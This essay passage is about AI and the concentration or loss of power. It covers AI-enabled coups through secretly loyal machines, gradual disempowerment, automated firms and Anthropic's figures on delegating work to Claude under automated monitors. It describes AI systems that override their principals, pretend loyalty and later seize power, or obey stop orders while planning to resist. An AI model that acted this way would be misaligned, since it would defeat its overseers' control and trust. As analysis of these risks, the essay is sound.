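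Hanson answers that anyone can dismiss any theory by pointing to its assumptions, and that people who think AI is a special case should show why. His reply seems fair when the AI systems are only somewhat better than people and many of them compete for work. It is less convincing for a superintelligence, because nobody has employed an agent that could outthink everyone else put together.

Economists' ideas may still be useful for studying existing AI systems. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that they apply to AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals, and to one AI system that delegates work to another. A comment on Hanson's post describes an experiment in which Phelps and Ranson (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task and found that agents based on both models overrode what their principals wanted. Both models are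 long out of date, but the same method would work on newer ones.

### Rulers who no longer need people

If power depends on the cooperation of others, as Hume said of the sultan and his soldiers, an AI that nobody trusts will find it hard to rule. But needing others' cooperation also restrains human rulers, and AI could remove that need.

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They planned to storm the Russian parliament building, but special forces commanders refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days.

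Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without such people. They mean systems that surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They acknowledge that such systems were far beyond the AI of 2025.

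A head of state might openly demand machines loyal to him. In one scenario, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. Engineers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. The robots then follow some illegal orders, including ones that help him stage a coup.

The head of an AI company might instead make AI systems secretly loyal to him. He could replace his engineers with obedient AI systems and order them to build this loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would then build it into its successor, until the armed forces bought systems that secretly answered to him. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to hack an army's robots, or to design and build weapons without human workers who might warn the public.

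Replacing people with copies of one AI system can make a plot much more likely to succeed. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers to obey, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If 100 copies of one AI system replace the officers, and the system has the same 5% chance of refusing, the copies all obey or all refuse, so the plot has a 95% chance of success. Real officers influence each other, and a plot can succeed despite a few refusals, so the true difference would be smaller.

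One possible remedy is to make the AI system refuse illegal orders. If engineers could do this reliably, every copy would refuse, whereas a human army will usually contain some people willing to obey.

Forethought notes that a coup would not require a fully automated army, because in the past a few battalions have been enough if the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Once in power, the new ruler could use machines to replace striking workers and then his own supporters, so he would need hardly anyone's support to keep ruling.

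Whoever commanded armed robots would still depend on people for fuel, ammunition and repairs until machines could do that work too. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, including its purchase price, and that mass production could bring this below $1. At that price, robots would cost less than most human workers, but they would first have to become much more capable to replace them.

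Forethought's own report raises some of the best objections to its argument. Armies are cautious about weapons that act without human control, and many people would demand that such weapons obey the law. In 2025, secret loyalties in AI systems took a lot of technical work to create and were easy to detect. If several companies had equally good systems, they could keep each other in check. The argument therefore depends on a crisis that makes armies hurry, or on one group getting well ahead of everyone who might inspect its work.

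Forethought recommends auditing AI systems for hidden loyalties, buying military systems from several suppliers, and never letting one person command enough of them to seize power. Other principals use much the same methods, but here they have to work in advance, because a country that can dismiss a bad general may not be able to dismiss a ruler whose army consists of machines loyal to him.

Competition between countries makes it harder to keep people in charge of weapons. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), military leaders will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and potentially cheaper, and refusing to replace them may look irresponsible. The paper suggests that each country might do best to insist that its enemies keep humans in control. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system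 reported five American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, which benefited Americans as much as Russians.

A ruler who replaced his army with AI systems would also have nobody left to protect him from them. Forethought warns that a coup using AI systems that only pretended to be loyal might succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves. The Mamluks similarly took power from the heir of the sultan who had bought them.

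### Losing power without a coup

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that people could lose power even if nobody set out to take it from them. They call this gradual disempowerment. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) summarizes and criticizes their argument.

According to this argument, institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need soldiers, officials and taxpayers. As AI becomes better and cheaper than people at these jobs, companies and governments that use it gain an advantage over those that don't. People then lose their wages and their part in decisions.

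When people lose influence in one area, they become more likely to lose it in others. A government that gets most of its taxes from automated companies has less reason to care what voters think, and may write laws that suit those companies. AI systems also produce more and more of what people read and watch, which changes what people ask their governments for. Institutions may eventually run efficiently by their own standards but no longer serve human interests, and people may be unable to regain control.

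Some political scientists think that rulers who get their money from oil have less need to please taxpayers, and AI revenue might have a similar effect. But Norway has remained a democracy since discovering its first big oil field in 1969, probably because its democracy was already well established. Citizens who already have strong political rights may likewise be able to keep them if their governments come to rely on AI revenue.

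Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only the feedback that makes things worse. People notice when they are losing power, form movements and resist. They also act on what they expect, just as customers who believe a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. He therefore thinks that conflict over AI may begin before the most advanced systems exist, and that a smooth decline is unlikely.

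Many people would surely resist losing power to AI systems, but whether they succeed depends on how much institutions still need them. A strike works because the employer loses money when nobody is working, so it would do little to a company without human employees. People would have the most leverage early on, when they had lost the least and might see less reason to use it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that the convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either depend on AI systems that don't do what people want, or end with some people holding power over the rest. If AI systems obey their owners, the owners keep power even if everyone else loses it.

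Defenders of the argument answer that most AI systems will work for organizations, which often serve people badly. For example, a company's AI managers might follow its rules and maximize profit, while the pension funds that own the company have AI managers that follow the funds' rules and maximize returns. Every system would be doing what it is supposed to do, but a pensioner who preferred a clean river to a slightly larger pension would have no obvious way to get it. She could still vote for a law against pollution, so the problem becomes severe only if voting stops working too. Some shareholders and politicians would presumably also notice that they disliked the results and change the rules.

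### Automated firms and unpaid machines

Patel forecasts that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in ordinary business, and that competition could bring about much of this without any plan. Suppose two firms start at the same size. One requires a manager's approval for every important decision and grows by 10% a year. The other leaves those decisions to AI and grows by 20%. After 20 years the second is almost six times as large as the first. The assumption that firms grow faster without human approval may be false, especially if their AI systems make expensive mistakes. If it is true, a firm that keeps people in charge will grow more slowly than competitors that don't.

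The second firm's profits might go to people rather than to its AI systems. Grace thinks it quite plausible that such systems won't receive wages, because people pay workers to motivate them, and an AI presumably does the work it was trained for without pay. If AI systems also can't own property or vote, most of what they produce will enrich their human owners. She thinks they might still gain a little influence through their work. For example, a system that writes advertisements could word them to sell the product and also slightly further its own aims.

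Employers may also avoid more independent AI systems because they can't easily check what such a system values or how it will behave in a new situation. Grace expects that where trust matters, people with simpler AI tools will often get the job unless the more independent system is much better at it. This protection weakens as the systems improve. It would disappear if people gave AI systems rights, and Grace imagines persuasive systems winning sympathy by claiming to be an oppressed minority. She adds that even systems without rights might eventually take power if they became capable enough.

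Grace also observes that the argument for AI takeover would apply almost unchanged to corporations. They pursue goals, accomplish far more than any individual, and have interests that differ from the public's, yet most people don't expect them to destroy humanity. One possible reason she mentions is that corporations are made of people, who can to some extent rein them in. Employees can refuse to break the law, tell a journalist about it, or resign. The automated firms Patel has in mind would have no such employees, so the history of corporations is less reassuring about them than about existing firms.

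AI systems may control property even if they aren't allowed to own it. A human director might legally run a company but sign whatever its AI system proposed, because he couldn't judge the proposals and had always done well by accepting them. His position would be much like that of the last Merovingian kings, who kept the throne while the mayors of the palace ran the kingdom.

### How much people have handed over

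Anthropic has published figures on how much of its research it delegates to its AI model, Claude, using a scale from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI does everything by itself. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude worked at this level on 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, meaning the AI did at least large portions of it under close direction, but none was at AL5.

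Anthropic measured itself, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work. Anthropic builds Claude and knows it well, so it has probably delegated more to AI than a typical hospital or ministry.

The figures on supervision may matter more than the 26%. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in August. A second system reviewed the records afterwards. Mint reports that this system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and that about 50 of these went to a human. Business Today adds that one or two in every thousand transcripts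 were flagged, so people saw only about one transcript in one or two million through this channel.

People at Anthropic now depend on automated systems to choose which pieces of AI work to review, though staff presumably saw much more of the agents' work in other ways, such as by reading the results. Checking every transcript by hand would be impossible, and a good monitor may catch more than a tired or bored human would. But as with the three auditors, relying on monitors works well only if they don't share the agents' blind spots.

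All of these figures measure who does the work, not who has authority over it. Anthropic can still switch Claude off, but doing so is becoming more disruptive. It would have delayed little of Anthropic's research in February and much more in August. A rival that kept its own systems running would gain from the delay.

### Whose power is it?

An AI system can give its owner great power without having any of its own. One test is who gets their way when the two disagree. If Anthropic orders Claude to stop and it stops, Anthropic has the power, however much of the work Claude was doing. Anthropic also has the power under Dahl's definition, because its order changes what Claude does.

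The table applies this test to the outcomes that people fear.

| Outcome | Who gets their way | Who loses power |
|---|---|---|
| Coup with loyal machines | The ruler | Nearly everyone else |
| Automated firms with attentive owners | The owners | Workers, and perhaps voters |
| Gradual disempowerment | No one in particular | Nearly everyone, perhaps including the owners |
| AI takeover | The AI systems | Everyone |

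An AI system that stops when told to may still not be under its owner's control. A system that planned to resist later would also stop, for the same reason that a disloyal general obeys until his troops are in place. An owner may also have the right to overrule the system but be unable to use it without heavy losses, or he may never disagree with the system because it writes every report he reads. Control can therefore pass from owners to the system without any visible change, for example when owners stop paying attention.

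*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarizes several ways Bales thinks AI could disempower people. AI systems might actively exercise power over people, undermine people's ability to get what they want, or play the key role in deciding humanity's future. In the last case, people could be rich and not have to take orders from AI but still have little say in what happens next, like residents of a well-run city governed by foreigners.

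*Reframing AI Loss of Control* also argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. A patient under anesthetic has no control over the surgeon, but she chose the operation, and the courts will punish him if he steals her kidney. She is safe because other people are awake and able to act for her. If AI systems ran the hospital, the courts and the police, her safety would depend on whether those systems protected her even though nobody could force them to.
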